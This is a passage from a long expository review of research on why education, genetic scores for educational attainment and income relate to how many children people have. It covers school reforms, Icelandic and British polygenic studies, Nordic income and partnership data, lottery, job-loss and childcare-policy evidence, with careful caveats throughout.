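Wages do not explain the difference in the way the time-cost argument would suggest. Across Europe, an extra year of compulsory schooling raised women's earnings by 5% to 10%, but Devereux and Hart found no gain in pay for the English women affected by the 1947 law. Yet the English women had fewer children, while Continental women, whose time had become more valuable, had at least as many. The Continental result could still fit the argument if the income effect was stronger there, as Fort and colleagues suspect because fewer Continental women had paid jobs. The English result needs another explanation, such as a fall in teenage births that women did not make up for later.

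### Why the laws say little about university

A school-leaving law changes the schooling only of girls who would otherwise have left as soon as they could. Fort and colleagues estimated that on the Continent these girls were 81% more likely than the average woman in the sample to have grown up with ten books or fewer at home, and 57% more likely to come from a large household. In England the figures were 25% and 23%.

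The results of the reforms are compatible with a large effect of university on family size, or with none, because an extra year of school at 15 is very different from four years at university. The extra year keeps a girl in class at an age when few women have children, and it rarely leads to a career that a year's absence would set back. A university student spends most of her early twenties studying and may spend the next ten years establishing herself in a profession. She is also more likely to be in the high-scoring group that the divergence argument is mainly about.

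Twin studies offer some evidence about higher levels of schooling. Twins grow up in the same home, and identical twins also have the same genes, so comparing a woman with her less-schooled twin removes much of the usual bias. Amin and Behrman made this comparison using a Minnesota registry whose members averaged more than 13 years of schooling. Fort and colleagues report that the twin with more schooling tended to have fewer children but was no more likely to have none. If that holds generally, schooling reduces the number of children mothers have, but something else, such as upbringing, explains the higher childlessness of educated women in older cohorts.

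The twin comparison has its own weakness, because something must have led one sister to stay in education while the other left. If one dropped out because she became pregnant at 19, the comparison again includes the effect of births on schooling. One sister might also have been more interested in studying and less interested in having children, even though they shared a home and genes.

Salvanes examined reforms in Norway that opened high school to adults over 25. More women finished high school and went on to further study, and they then earned more, were more likely to have a job and had fewer children. Men's education did not change, so the effect did not come through better-educated husbands. The time-cost argument predicts fewer children when a woman's pay rises. But studying at 28 also takes up years in which many women have children, and a woman who postpones a birth at that age has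 less time to have the child later than one who postpones it at 16.

The number of children women have also varies with what they study. Among Swedish women born in 1955–59 with a shorter tertiary education, midwives had 2.39 children on average and women who had studied the arts had 1.65, according to *Educational field, economic uncertainty, and fertility decline in Finland in 2010–2019*. That gap of about 0.7 is more than three times the gap between Swedish women with only primary schooling (about 2.1 children) and those with tertiary education (about 1.9). Midwives and arts graduates spent similar numbers of years in education, so length of education cannot account for the difference. Women who love children may choose midwifery, or midwives may find it easier to get a secure job and return to it after a birth.

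## Genetic scores for education and number of children

One of the main problems with data on schooling is that having a baby at 18 can end a girl's education, so less schooling may be a result of having children rather than a cause. Genetic scores for education avoid this problem because having children doesn't change a woman's DNA. Other problems remain, partly because parents pass on their homes, habits and neighbourhoods along with their genes, so high scores can be associated with small families even if none of the variants in the score affects how many children people have.

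### What an education score measures

The largest early study came from deCODE genetics, an Icelandic company whose genealogical database covers nearly all living Icelanders. In *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017) built a score from 620,000 places in the genome where people's DNA differs. They weighted these variants using data from 278,948 people outside Iceland, so that they could test the score on people they had not used to build it. Among 46,079 Icelanders whose schooling they knew, the score explained 3.74% of the variation in schooling, while the strongest single variant explained 0.10%.

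The score explains 3.74% of the variation in schooling. A score one standard deviation higher goes with about 0.7 of a year more schooling. Among 1,577 Icelanders who had taken an intelligence test, it also went with 3.8 more IQ points. These are average differences, so two people one standard deviation apart could easily have the same schooling and IQ, or the one with the higher score could have less schooling or a lower IQ.

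The weights reflect anything that keeps people in education, not only ability. Icelanders with higher scores also smoked less, weighed less for their height and tended to live longer. Kong and colleagues suspect that the score reflects both cognitive ability and a tendency to plan ahead and wait for rewards.

Part of a score's predictive power comes from the home. Parents with many of the variants that raise the score tend to be better educated themselves, and they may read to their children more or live near better schools. *Population phenomena inflate genetic associations of complex social traits* compared the education scores of 1,095 children with their achievement at 16. A score one standard deviation higher went with achievement 0.34 standard deviations higher, or 0.22 after adjusting for both parents' scores. About a third of the link therefore came from something other than the variants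 the child had inherited.

Marriage patterns also inflate the weights. Well-educated people tend to marry each other, so both parents pass on variants that favour schooling. Because these variants tend to occur together, each one's effect looks larger than it is. Ancestry can also inflate the weights if people from one region have both more of certain variants and better schools. Geneticists adjust for broad differences in ancestry but may miss finer ones.

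Comparing siblings removes most of these influences. *Polygenic prediction of occupational status GWAS elucidates genetic and environmental interplay* compared more than 29,500 siblings in UK Biobank, a research database of about half a million British volunteers. Scores for occupational status predicted differences between siblings less than half as well as differences between unrelated people, and the results for education and income were similar.

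The meaning of a genetic score for education also changes over time. *Understanding indirect assortative mating and its intergenerational consequences for educational attainment* estimated a genetic correlation of 0.60 between schooling in the parents' generation and in their children's, where 1 would mean that the same variants mattered in both. Some of the variants that kept people in school in the 1960s may have had little effect on their children's schooling.

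### Early births in Iceland

Kong and colleagues compared the genetic scores for education of 109,120 Icelanders born from 1910 to 1975 with the number of children they had. Each extra unit of the score went with 0.084 fewer children for women, about 3% of their average of 2.84, and 0.054 fewer for men. The score was linked much more strongly to when people had their first child, which was 0.59 years later per unit for women and 0.44 years later for men.

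The researchers then counted only the children people had at or after a given age, and raised that age a year at a time. Counting all births, a thousand women with scores one unit above the average had 84 fewer children than a thousand average women. This gap disappeared when the researchers left out births at 21 or younger, which made up 18% of all births to the women. For men, the link between score and number of children disappeared without births at 22 or younger. Higher-scoring women also had fewer children between 22 and 30, but they had enough extra children after 30 to make up for it.

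Women with higher scores had fewer births than other women in their teens and very early twenties, but more in their thirties. This doesn't fit the divergence argument's suggestion that other goals compete with parenthood. If they did, the higher scorers should also have had fewer births in their thirties, when careers and other interests are well established. They may have wanted just as many children as anyone else and been less likely to start before they meant to.

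In British data too, the genetic variants associated with schooling are linked more closely to age at first birth than to number of children. *Schizophrenia risk and reproductive success* used UK Biobank to estimate genetic correlations, which measure how similarly genetic variants are associated with two traits. Schooling had a genetic correlation of 0.81 with age at first birth and −0.35 with number of children.

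Schooling explains only part of the link in Iceland between genetic scores for education and number of children. Among women whose education was known, an extra unit of the score went with 0.097 fewer children before adjusting for schooling and 0.071 fewer afterwards. The reduction of 0.026 is about what one would expect. An extra unit goes with 0.7 of a year more schooling, and each year of schooling went with 0.045 fewer children, so schooling could account for only about 0.03. Even among women who left school at the legal minimum, those with higher scores had fewer children.

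Icelandic men with higher scores had smaller families, although men with more schooling did not. When both were included in the calculation, each extra unit of the score was associated with 0.061 fewer children, and each extra year of schooling with 0.011 more.

Measured ability doesn't explain the men's results either. If the score affected family size only through IQ, then 0.054 fewer children for 3.8 extra IQ points would mean about a fifth of a child fewer for every 15 points. But Swedish and Norwegian men with higher test scores had more children. Icelandic men might differ from their neighbours, but it seems more likely that the score partly reflects traits other than reasoning ability, and that these traits are linked to having children later or having fewer of them. A habit of planning ahead, as Kong and colleagues suggest, would fit this explanation and Caplan's argument that people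 with foresight are more careful about sex.

Single variants can show the same pattern. One on chromosome 17 is associated with less schooling and a smaller space inside the skull, and Icelanders who carried it had slightly more children and had them earlier. Most variants have effects too small to detect individually, so geneticists add them together.

Kong and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Jonathan Beauchamp, which also found that, among about 20,000 Americans born between 1931 and 1953, a higher genetic propensity for education went with fewer children. Meitern and Hõrak cite Fieder and Huber's analysis of the Wisconsin study of high school graduates. It found that graduates of both sexes who had more schooling had fewer children, but that a genetic predisposition for education reduced family size only among men. In Iceland the genetic link was stronger among women.

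### How fast the Icelandic average fell

As expected, the average score in Iceland fell from one birth cohort to the next. The researchers collected most of their DNA samples between 1998 and 2014, so people born in 1915 could take part only if they had lived into their eighties. Because people with higher scores live longer, the oldest participants had a higher average score than their generation had at birth, which made the later fall look steeper than it was. Among people born since 1940, few of whom had died, the average fell by about 0.012 units per decade.

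Kong and colleagues also used family sizes to calculate the expected fall in the average score. A child gets half its genes from its mother, so the mothers' contribution per generation is half of −0.084 divided by the average of 2.84 children, or about −0.015 units. Mothers gave birth at an average age of 27.5, so this is a fall of about 0.005 units per decade. Fathers add about 0.003. Higher scorers also had their children later, which speeds up the fall in a growing population. Including this effect brings the total to about 0.010 units per decade, which the researchers consider a reasonable estimate for people born from 1910 to 1990.

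Over those 80 years the fall would be about 0.08 units, equivalent to about three weeks of schooling and a third of an IQ point. But the score misses most of the genetic influence on education. If all the relevant variants together explain 30% of the variation in schooling, and those missing from the score affect family size in the same way, the full genetic component falls by 0.028 units per decade, which would correspond to 0.30 IQ points.

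The researchers tested this way of scaling up by making a weaker score from fewer people's data, which explained 2.52% of the variation instead of 3.74%. The expected rate of decline was higher with the stronger score, by the factor they had predicted. This supports the formula over that range, but the variants still missing may not behave in the same way. The test also does not remove the effects of home and marriage, which inflate both scores.

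### British results by income and education

Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui calculated 33 polygenic scores for 409,629 British people of European descent in UK Biobank, born between about 1940 and 1970. They compared the scores with the number of children each person had, using the 348,595 participants old enough to have completed their families. UK Biobank's volunteers are richer and better educated than the population, so the researchers gave more weight to the kinds of people who rarely volunteer. This weighting made the links between the scores and family size 48% larger on average.

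Of the 33 scores, 23 had a clear link with number of children. People who scored one standard deviation higher for education had about 3.0% fewer children, or roughly 0.05 fewer per person. The percentage is close to that for Icelandic women. People with higher scores for cognitive ability had 1.4% fewer children. Higher scores for traits that tend to keep people from finishing their education were linked to having more children. People with higher scores for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) had 2.6% more, and those with higher scores for taking up smoking had 2.3% more.

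The links between genetic scores and number of children were stronger among people with less money and education. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui compared the poorest households with the richest, using only scores that had a clear link among the poorest and a link in the same direction among the richest. The typical link was about seven times as strong among the poorest. It was about three and a half times as strong among people who had left school before 16 as among those who had stayed in education past 18, and nearly four times as strong among people living without a partner as among those living with one. It was also stronger among people who had had more than three sexual partners.

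The time-cost argument predicts that genetic scores for education or ability will be more strongly linked to family size among poorer and single people if σ, the rate at which extra income loses its value, lies between ½ and 1. The divergence argument suggests that the link should be strongest among the richest and most educated people, because they have more ways to pursue their other goals. In Britain, the link was weakest in that group.

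The groups are an imperfect test of either argument, because people's scores and their children both affect which group they end up in. In middle age or later, participants reported their income and whether they lived with a partner. By then, a woman who had raised her children alone may have married, or a married mother may have divorced. A mother who worked part-time for fifteen years may be in a poor household because she had children, while the theory concerns the wage she could have earned.

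Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui estimated how much of the link between each genetic score and number of children ran through schooling, using a method much like Meisenberg's path analysis. Schooling, measured by the age at which people left education, explained 25% of the typical link, 38% of the link for the education score and 39% for the cognitive ability score. They think a better measure of earning power would explain more. But their estimates, like Meisenberg's, may be too high if some participants left school because they were pregnant. In Iceland, schooling explained about a quarter of the link among women.

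Differences in people's willingness to take risks seem to explain little of the links between genetic scores and number of children. Allowing for them hardly changed the typical link, although the survey measured willingness to take risks with a single yes-or-no question. Welfare payments also seem an unlikely cause, because most of the links stayed much the same across decades in which spending on child benefits varied considerably.

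The other possibility they raised is that people with higher scores want children less, which is close to the divergence argument. In their model, this difference affects family size more among high earners, because they lose more pay by having children. The link between the scores and number of children should then be strongest among the rich, but the data show it is weakest there. This counts against the idea that a weaker wish for children explains the pattern, but only if the model correctly describes how people weigh children against income.

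### Mothers who started early and late

The British link also depended on when women had their first child. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui divided mothers into three groups of similar size, according to whether they had their first child at 22 or younger, at 23 to 27, or at 28 or older. In an earlier version of the study, the education score had no clear link with number of children in the youngest group, but higher scorers had more children in the two older groups. A higher ADHD score went with more children in the youngest group and fewer in the others. One sentence in the published article reverses the directions for the education score, evidently by mistake. In a statement from the University of East Anglia, Hugh-Jones confirmed that among older mothers, selection favoured the scores that go with higher earnings.

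Higher scorers can have fewer children overall, even if they have at least as many as low scorers who start at a similar age, because fewer of them start early. Suppose women who start early have 2.6 children each, whatever their score, while among those who start late, high scorers have 1.85 and low scorers 1.75. If 20% of high scorers and 40% of low scorers start early, high scorers average 2.0 children and low scorers 2.09.

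Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui suggest that the income effect dominates among women who start at the same age, so those with higher earning power can afford more children. Their model produces this reversal only if children require money as well as time. The reversal may also arise because the scores predict which age group a woman falls into, as Hugh-Jones warns in a blog post, *The natural selection paper, part 1*. Low-scoring women who had their first child at 33 were unusual, and some may have waited because they had trouble finding a partner or conceiving. Such women would probably have small families for reasons unrelated to income.

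Childlessness contributed more to the link in Britain than in Iceland. When Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui left out people with no children, 27 of the 33 links became weaker, typically by 41%. Only about 6% of the women in the Icelandic sample had no children, so childlessness could not contribute much there. The British link comes partly from higher scorers who never had children and partly from those who started late.

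### The same tests in the United States

Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui chose their model after they had seen the British pattern, so it needed testing on other people. Hugh-Jones and Edwards tested it with the Health and Retirement Study, a survey of older Americans. They examined 68 polygenic scores in 8,827 white participants, mostly born between 1920 and 1960. Scores that went with more schooling again tended to go with fewer children, and the correlation across the 68 scores was −0.83. The same pattern appeared among 2,319 Black participants, though the estimates were less precise.

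This result fits the time-cost argument, but Hugh-Jones and Edwards acknowledge that any theory in which more education goes with smaller families would predict it. The more demanding test was whether the links were stronger in the groups where the time-cost argument predicts they would be.

The sample of fewer than 9,000 people was too small to estimate the difference between groups precisely for any one score. The researchers therefore counted how many of the 68 scores had a stronger link in the expected group; chance alone would give about 34. They repeated the count on many random redraws of the participants to estimate the range in which the true number probably lay.

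| Group in which theory expects a stronger link | Britain: typical strength of link compared with the opposite group | United States: scores out of 68 with a stronger link (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Lower income | about 7 times | 49 (41 to 57) |
| Without a partner, or unmarried | about 4 times | 43 (35 to 51) |
| Less education | about 3.5 times | 33 (20 to 46) |
| Younger at first birth | direction often reversed | 42 (30 to 54) |

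The theory's predictions held for income and marriage. For education, the count was almost exactly what chance would produce, and for age at first birth, the range included 34. The scores for education and ADHD had shown large differences in Britain. When these scores were examined more closely, seven of eight differences were in the expected direction, but all could have been due to chance.

The researchers say that differences as large as the British ones would surely have been visible even in this smaller sample. They suggest that extra income may lose its value at a different rate for Americans, which would weaken the prediction, or that the smaller American welfare state made a difference. A third possibility is that race accounts for some of the gap between rich and poor in the United States, so the differences among white people alone are smaller. All three are guesses made after the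 result, to fit the theory to American figures on education that it did not predict.

The same data help test whether the gradient steepens as people gain options. In Britain, the links between number of children and the scores for education and cognitive ability were stronger among people born after 1950 than among those born earlier, as both arguments predict. But when Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui used participants' numbers of siblings to study their parents' generation, the links were stronger still. In the United States, 44 of the 68 scores were more strongly linked to number of children among people born after 1942 than among those born before, which could just barely be due to chance.

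### Brothers and sisters

Selection requires only a correlation between score and family size. Judging the two arguments about ability also requires knowing whether the variants themselves affect family size, or whether only the homes in which people with high scores tend to grow up do.

Siblings provide a natural experiment because a child inherits one of each parent's two copies of a gene at random. Two sisters grow up in the same home, but one may inherit more of the genetic variants associated with more schooling. If these variants affect family size, she should tend to have fewer children than her sister.

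Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui compared siblings on 29 genetic scores, using 31,169 people from 17,161 sibling groups. The links between the scores and family size were about 70% smaller than in the whole sample, and none could be distinguished from chance after correcting for the number of scores tested. If the link for the education score shrank by the typical amount, a score one standard deviation higher would go with about 16 fewer children per thousand people, a difference of less than 1%.

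They still see tentative evidence that the scores affect family size, because the direction and relative size of the sibling links tended to match those in the whole sample. Upbringing and other influences shared by a family probably explain much of the rest. Noise may explain some of it, since siblings differ less in their scores than unrelated people do.

Allowing for the siblings' education barely changed most of the results. Schooling seemed to explain a quarter of the typical link in the whole sample, but part of that may therefore come from homes that favoured both long schooling and small families. The time-cost argument could still be right, since sisters with the same schooling can earn very different amounts, but schooling is weak evidence for it here.

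### Rare variants that reduce the number of children

Polygenic scores add up the tiny effects of common variants. Some people also carry rare variants that seriously damage a gene. Gardner and colleagues reported in 2022 that men with more of these rare variants were more likely to be childless. This suggests that genetic disadvantages at school do not always go with larger families.

*Reproductive fitness and genetic risk of psychiatric disorders in the general population* studied 150,656 Icelanders without a psychiatric diagnosis. People with a higher polygenic score for ADHD had more children, but people with a higher score for autism had fewer and started later. Participants with rare copy-number variants (missing or repeated stretches of DNA) that substantially raise the risk of psychiatric illness had fewer children, and selection against these variants was stronger than against common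 ones.

Rare variants could help to explain why the lowest-scoring Swedish and Norwegian conscripts had so few children. If damaging variants lower both test scores and the chance of finding a partner, they would produce a group of low scorers who are often childless. Common variants could also make people with lower polygenic scores for education slightly more likely to have children earlier. The two patterns would affect different parts of the population, and a study that used only polygenic scores would miss the effect of rare variants.

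*Problems with studying directional natural selection in humans* describes a study of 785,604 Europeans that found 43 places in the genome linked to childlessness or number of children. These places were also linked to the age of puberty and menopause, sex hormones, and endometriosis, a disease that can make it hard to conceive. Variants like these can also affect how many children people have without affecting what they want or earn.

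Selection against damaging variants probably offsets the fall in education scores less than it seems to, because every generation also acquires new mutations. According to *Life without sex*, a study of people who have never had sex, a balance between selection and new mutations appears to maintain genetic variation in most human traits. If so, much of the selection against rare variants only removes damage that has recently arisen.

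### Why schooling and test scores rose while genetic scores fell

Hugh-Jones and Edwards used the link between family size and the genetic score for cognitive performance to estimate how much selection might lower IQ. Because the score contains error, they scaled the link up by the square root of the ratio of the trait's heritability to the share of variation that the score explains. This gave a genetic fall of 0.055 standard deviations per generation. To convert this into a change in test results, they multiplied it by the square root of a heritability of 0.51, or about 0.71. This gave a fall of 0.039 standard deviations, or about 0.6 IQ points, per generation.

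They say the figure "can only be considered a guess". It assumes, among other things, that heritability stays constant and that the same variants matter equally in every generation. The genetic correlation of 0.60 between parents' schooling and their children's suggests that the second assumption is wrong for education, and it may be wrong for IQ too. The sibling results are also a reason for caution, because part of the scores' predictive power comes from the homes people grow up in, not from the variants they carry.

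Even if the guess is right, other changes have been much larger. Kong and colleagues cite an estimate that IQ scores rose by 13.8 points between 1932 and 1978, or about 3 points per decade, which is ten times their scaled-up estimate of the genetic fall. They lacked the data to measure the rise in Iceland, but they expect that a similar one there would have hidden any genetic decline.

Average genetic scores for education can easily fall while educational results rise, because a score predicts where people stand relative to others in the same conditions. Suppose everybody in a country leaves school at 14, except a few with unusual talent or rich parents. Parliament then raises the leaving age to 16. Average schooling rises by nearly two years within a decade, although nobody's genes have changed. Over the following decade the average genetic score falls by 0.01 units, which reduces schooling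 by about two and a half days, so researchers would see the fall only in DNA.

Kong and colleagues stress that environments can also change the direction of selection. They reason that variants which help people to learn must have been an advantage at some time in human evolution. *Socio-economic status is a social construct with heritable components and genetic consequences* describes about 15,000 wills left by English men from the sixteenth to the twentieth century. The wealthiest left nearly twice as many surviving children as the poorest, probably in part because fewer of their children died. That pattern later reversed in much of the world. If the variants in today's education scores also helped people to become rich in the seventeenth century, selection may have favoured them then.

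## Whether earnings and time costs account for the pattern

The time-cost argument is about the pay that parents give up, which test scores, schooling and genetic scores indicate only roughly. Tax records measure pay directly, but having children affects what people earn, and earnings may affect how many children they have. The strongest evidence therefore comes from events that changed people's income or the cost of looking after a child for reasons unrelated to how many children they wanted.

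### Lifetime income of men and women

Pay in a single year is a poor guide to what a person can afford. A trainee surgeon may earn less at 25 than a bus driver, and a mother may earn little at 35 because she has small children. Kolk (2022), in *The relationship between life-course accumulated income and childbearing*, therefore added up each person's income year by year from the age of 20. He studied people born in Sweden from 1940 to 1970, using tax records for 1968 to 2012.

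Men with higher lifetime incomes had more children in every cohort. The poorest men averaged fewer than 1.5 children, while those in the higher brackets averaged well over two. Among women born in 1940, those with very low incomes had the largest families. Among women born in 1960, the poorest had the fewest children, and those with incomes somewhat above the median had the most.

These figures are for disposable income, which includes child allowances and parental leave pay. The Swedish state normally pays the allowance to the mother, so having children raises her measured income. Kolk also used earnings from work, which have the opposite bias because they exclude parental leave pay. By that measure, women born in 1940 with higher earnings clearly had fewer children. But among women born in 1960 and 1970, mothers of two had the highest earnings, childless women had low earnings, and mothers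 of five had the lowest. Mothers of two born in 1970 had earned more by the age of 42 than childless women, despite spending an average of more than two years away from work.

Kolk's explanation is that women born in 1940 contributed little to household income, so their own earnings mostly reflected whether they had a job at all. Day care and paid leave later made it easier to combine work and children, and women's earnings became a larger share of household income. He adds that his method cannot separate the effect of income on births from the effect of births on income, or from anything that affects both. A long illness, for example, may leave a woman with both low earnings and no children.

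*The Road to Parenthood* looked at first births in Sweden from 1968 to 2009 and also found that people with higher incomes were more likely to have a child. This link grew stronger over time, and the difference between the sexes shrank. Swedish parental leave pay may exaggerate the link. It depends on earnings before the birth, so couples who have already decided to have a child have a reason to earn more first.

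In Norway, the highest-earning men have far more children than the lowest-earning. Bratsberg, Kotsadam and Walther (2021), in *Male Fertility*, ranked men by their earnings relative to others born in the same year, averaged over adult life. Among men born in the late 1970s, 72% of the lowest-earning twentieth had no children at 40, compared with 11% of the highest-earning twentieth. The gap in the number of children between the bottom and top tenths grew from 0.88 for men born in 1951 to 1.34 for men born in 1979.

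Norwegian women differed less. Childlessness was highest among the lowest and the highest earners, and women about 15% of the way up the earnings ranking had the largest families. Over time, childlessness rose among the lowest earners and fell among the highest, and from about the 1975 cohort the top tenth of earners had more children than the bottom tenth.

The time-cost argument predicts the men's results and the negative gradient among Swedish women born in 1940. It explains less well why the women at the bottom in later cohorts had the fewest children, even though they would have lost the least pay by having them.

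### How much income explains among Swedish men

Abler men earn more, so income might fully explain why Swedish men with higher test scores have more children. Kolk and Barclay (2020), in *Do income and marriage mediate the relationship between cognitive ability and fertility?*, tested this among men born from 1951 to 1967. They divided each birth cohort into ten equal groups by total income in early and middle adulthood, then compared men with different scores in the same income group. They did the same for education, and repeated the analysis with full brothers.

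| Factors held constant | Extra children per score band, all men | Extra children per score band, brothers |
|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 0.034 | 0.074 |
| Also education and family background | 0.041 | 0.073 |
| Also income | 0.018 | 0.043 |

Education again explains none of the gradient. Income explains a little more than half of what remains among all men and about two-fifths among brothers. Much of the rest comes from the lowest scorers. Men in the lowest score band had 0.44 fewer children than men in the middle band, and the gap was still 0.32 when the researchers held education and income constant. But low scorers with above-average incomes had about as many children as high scorers. Such men were uncommon, and only 0.7% of the lowest band reached the top tenth of incomes, compared with 30% of the highest band.

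Comparing men with the same income also gives a rough test of whether abler men have different goals. Under the divergence argument, those with higher scores should have fewer children. Men in the top score band had 0.06 fewer children than men in the middle band with similar incomes and education, and were slightly more likely to have none. Among brothers, however, the difference disappeared. If ability itself turned men away from having children, the abler brother should have had fewer. The small difference between unrelated men might arise because high scorers come from smaller families or families with other habits that reduce births.

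Income in this analysis includes years after the men became fathers. If fatherhood leads men to work longer hours, or employers to prefer them, some of the apparent effect of income on births is an effect of births on income, and the calculation would overstate income's role. But income up to the mid-forties is an imperfect measure of what a man expected to earn when he decided whether to have a child, which would make income look less important than it is.

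### Finding a partner

Abler men might also have more children because women are more likely to choose them as partners. This is an alternative to both of the main explanations. It requires only that women prefer men with good jobs, or the qualities that lead to them, and not that abler men want more children or can better afford the number they want.

Marriage rates fit this explanation. Among Swedish men in the lowest score band, 45% had married by age 45, compared with 73% in the highest. Among men who had married, family size hardly varied with test score, though men in the lowest band had about 0.1 fewer children than the others. Kolk and Barclay conclude that low scorers have fewer children mainly because they fail to attract a partner for a stable relationship.

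People may marry because they want children, which makes the evidence weaker than it looks. Men who never wanted a family have less reason to marry, so excluding unmarried men also excludes many who chose not to have children. The Swedish registers also could not identify all unmarried couples who lived together, so the "never married" group includes some men in long-term relationships.

The same pattern appears in Norway, where the gap between low and high earners in the share living without a partner at 40 widened from 57 to 70 percentage points. Bratsberg and colleagues suggest that low earners became less attractive as partners as their pay fell further behind. Men in the top tenth earned six times as much at 40 as men in the bottom tenth in the oldest cohort, and 12 times as much in the youngest. Poor health and prison explain little, because few men received a disability pension or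 went to prison at 30, and neither became more common among low earners as their childlessness rose. Unrecorded fathers also explain little, since only 0.7% of birth records lack a father's name.

High-earning Norwegian men also had children with more partners on average than low earners. The average includes childless men, who count as zero, and this lowers the figure for low earners. Lappegård and Rønsen (2011), in *Socioeconomic differentials in multi-partner fertility among men*, found that disadvantaged men were the least likely to become fathers, but that disadvantaged and well-off fathers were both more likely than other fathers to have children with a new partner. Disadvantaged fathers may do so because their relationships break up more often.

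Partner choice could also lead abler women to have fewer children. Kolk and Barclay cite a few studies in which higher-scoring men were more likely to marry and higher-scoring women were less likely to. If able women insist on a partner at least as successful as themselves, they have fewer men to choose from, and may find one too late to have a second or third child. They would then have fewer children even if they wanted as many as other women and could afford to take time off work.

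The number of available partners matters too. AlphaGalileo's *Men now have fewer children than women*, a press release on a 2026 study by Schubert, Spoorenberg, Dudel and Skirbekk, reports that men's average number of children has fallen below women's worldwide for the first time. The study links this to a growing share of men in the population. Where men outnumber women, some men will have no partner even if everyone wants children, and the Nordic evidence suggests these will mostly be men with low incomes.

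### When people get more money

A lottery prize gives people more money without changing the pay they lose by taking time off work. In the economists' model, it therefore has only an income effect, and winners should have more children. Cesarini, Lindqvist, Östling and Terskaya (2023) tested this in *Fortunate Families?* by comparing Swedish lottery players who had the same chance of winning but won different amounts. Because luck decided who won, winners should not have differed beforehand from other players in how many children they wanted.

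Men who won more in the lottery were more likely to marry, less likely to divorce, and had more children. Women who won more had no detectable increase in births, though they were more likely to divorce in the short run. The men's result supports the idea that extra money leads to larger families. But if money mattered only because it made children affordable, women who won should have had more children as well. The researchers think wealth makes men more attractive as husbands, which fits the partner-choice explanation. Winning might also have raised women's births by too little to detect.

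Booms that raise men's wages have similar results. Bratsberg and colleagues cite research on the Appalachian coal boom of the 1970s, which raised men's earnings and led to more births, and on the American fracking boom, which led to more births inside and outside marriage. These studies measured births to women in an area, so they cannot show which men became fathers.

Jessamyn Schaller (2016), in *Booms, Busts, and Fertility*, separated demand for men's work from demand for women's. Some American industries employ mostly men and others mostly women, so a national boom in one industry changes men's and women's job prospects by different amounts, depending on which industries an area has. Births rose where men's job prospects improved and fell somewhat where women's improved. The time-cost argument predicts this difference if mothers do most of the childcare. The divergence argument gives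 no reason to expect it, since better-paid men also gain more ways to pursue other goals.

### When people lose their jobs

A man who loses his job has less money but more time. If the cost of time mattered most, unemployment would be a good moment to have a child. Bratsberg and colleagues tested the effect of job loss using bankruptcies in Norway from 1995 to 2015. They compared men aged 25 to 35 who had worked for a private firm two years before it went bankrupt with brothers whose employers did not fail. They tracked each man's changes over time, which removes fixed differences between the brothers, such as one being more easy-going.

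A year after the bankruptcy, the affected men were 1.3 percentage points (13%) less likely to have a child that year and 2 points more likely to have no partner. Their yearly chance of having a child later recovered, but they did not make up for the births they had missed. Ten years on, they earned about 11% less than they otherwise would have, had 0.042 fewer children on average, and were 1.2 points more likely to be childless.

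The researchers used these figures to estimate how much of the link between men's pay and fatherhood is caused by pay. If the effect scales in proportion, a man who earned 2.7 times as much (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale) would have 0.37 more children. In the population, men who earned that much more had 0.61 more children. About 60% of the link would therefore be causal, or 46% if measured by childlessness instead of number of children.

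In that calculation, all the effects of a bankruptcy are attributed to lost pay. Losing a job can also make a man depressed or force him to move, so Bratsberg and colleagues say the calculation would not meet the standards of a formal test. Earnings at the failing firms had also started to fall up to four years before the bankruptcy, so the men who stayed may have differed from their brothers in ways that changed over time. However, the two groups had similar trends in births and relationships before the firms failed.

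By contrast, Bratsberg and colleagues report that in studies of couples in Austria and Finland, women who lost their jobs when a firm closed had fewer children, but men's job losses had no effect on births. They point out that these studies mostly left out men who were single when they lost their jobs, and so missed those who then failed to find a partner. This supports the partner-choice explanation, since job loss affects men's family size mainly where it could affect whether they find a partner.

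The simplest version of the time-cost argument does not easily explain the women's results. An unemployed woman gives up no wages this month by having a baby, so she should be more likely to have one. However, a woman who has just lost her job may have to prove herself to a new employer, and a baby at that point could cost her years of higher pay. Economists can explain the results this way if they count the effect on pay over a whole career, but almost any change in births could then fit the argument unless researchers measure that effect separately.

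### Cheaper childcare and paid leave

Childcare reforms reduce the time a parent needs to spend at home. Rindfuss, Guilkey, Morgan and Kravdal (2010), in *Child-Care Availability and Fertility in Norway*, used the fact that Norwegian municipalities opened day care places at different times. They estimated that going from no places to places for 60% of preschool children led the average woman to have 0.5 to 0.7 more children by age 35. They allowed for lasting differences between municipalities, because those where people like children may open more day care.

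A German expansion of care for children under three had a smaller effect. In *Children of a (Policy) Revolution*, Bauernschuster, Hener and Rainer (2016) found that a ten-percentage-point increase in coverage raised births by about 3%. If that effect continued up to 60% coverage, it would add roughly a quarter of a child to an average of 1.4, less than half the Norwegian estimate. That would still close much of the gap in family size between more and less educated women in many countries, if the extra births were mostly to educated women.

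Paid leave offers a closer test of the time-cost argument, because it can replace the earnings whose loss is supposed to deter high earners from having children. Until 2007, Germany paid a flat allowance of €300 a month to parents with modest incomes, for up to two years. It then began paying 67% of a parent's previous net earnings, up to €1,800 a month, for about a year. A doctor therefore gained far more than a cleaner. Anna Raute (2019), in *Can Financial Incentives Reduce the Baby Gap?*, found that over the next five years births to women with tertiary education rose by up to 22% relative to births to less educated women.

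This is some of the best evidence for the time-cost argument. The reform did not change how much anyone wanted children or liked working, yet the women who stood to lose the most pay responded the most. But five years is too short to tell whether they had more children or just had them sooner. Some poorer mothers also lost a year of payments, so part of the relative rise could reflect fewer births to them.

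In Norway, by contrast, the government increased fully paid leave from 18 to 35 weeks between 1987 and 1992, and *What Is the Case for Paid Maternity Leave?* (Dahl, Løken, Mogstad and Salvanes, 2016) found little effect on women's completed fertility. This does not contradict the German result, because a few months of pay are a small part of the cost of a child over twenty years, and Norwegian mothers already had leave. It suggests that adding to generous policies raises fertility less than introducing them.

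### Buying childcare

In the time-cost model, family size falls and then rises with earnings if high earners can hire carers. *Do Highly Educated Women Choose Smaller Families?* (Hazan and Zoabi, 2015) found this pattern by level of education in the United States, using births recorded in a large government survey from 2001 to 2011. Women with some college education had the lowest fertility rate, equivalent to about 1.8 children over a lifetime, while women with advanced degrees had nearly 2.0. The best educated also worked the most hours. Hazan and Zoabi attribute both facts to nannies, cleaners and other services, which a lawyer can easily afford and a secretary cannot.

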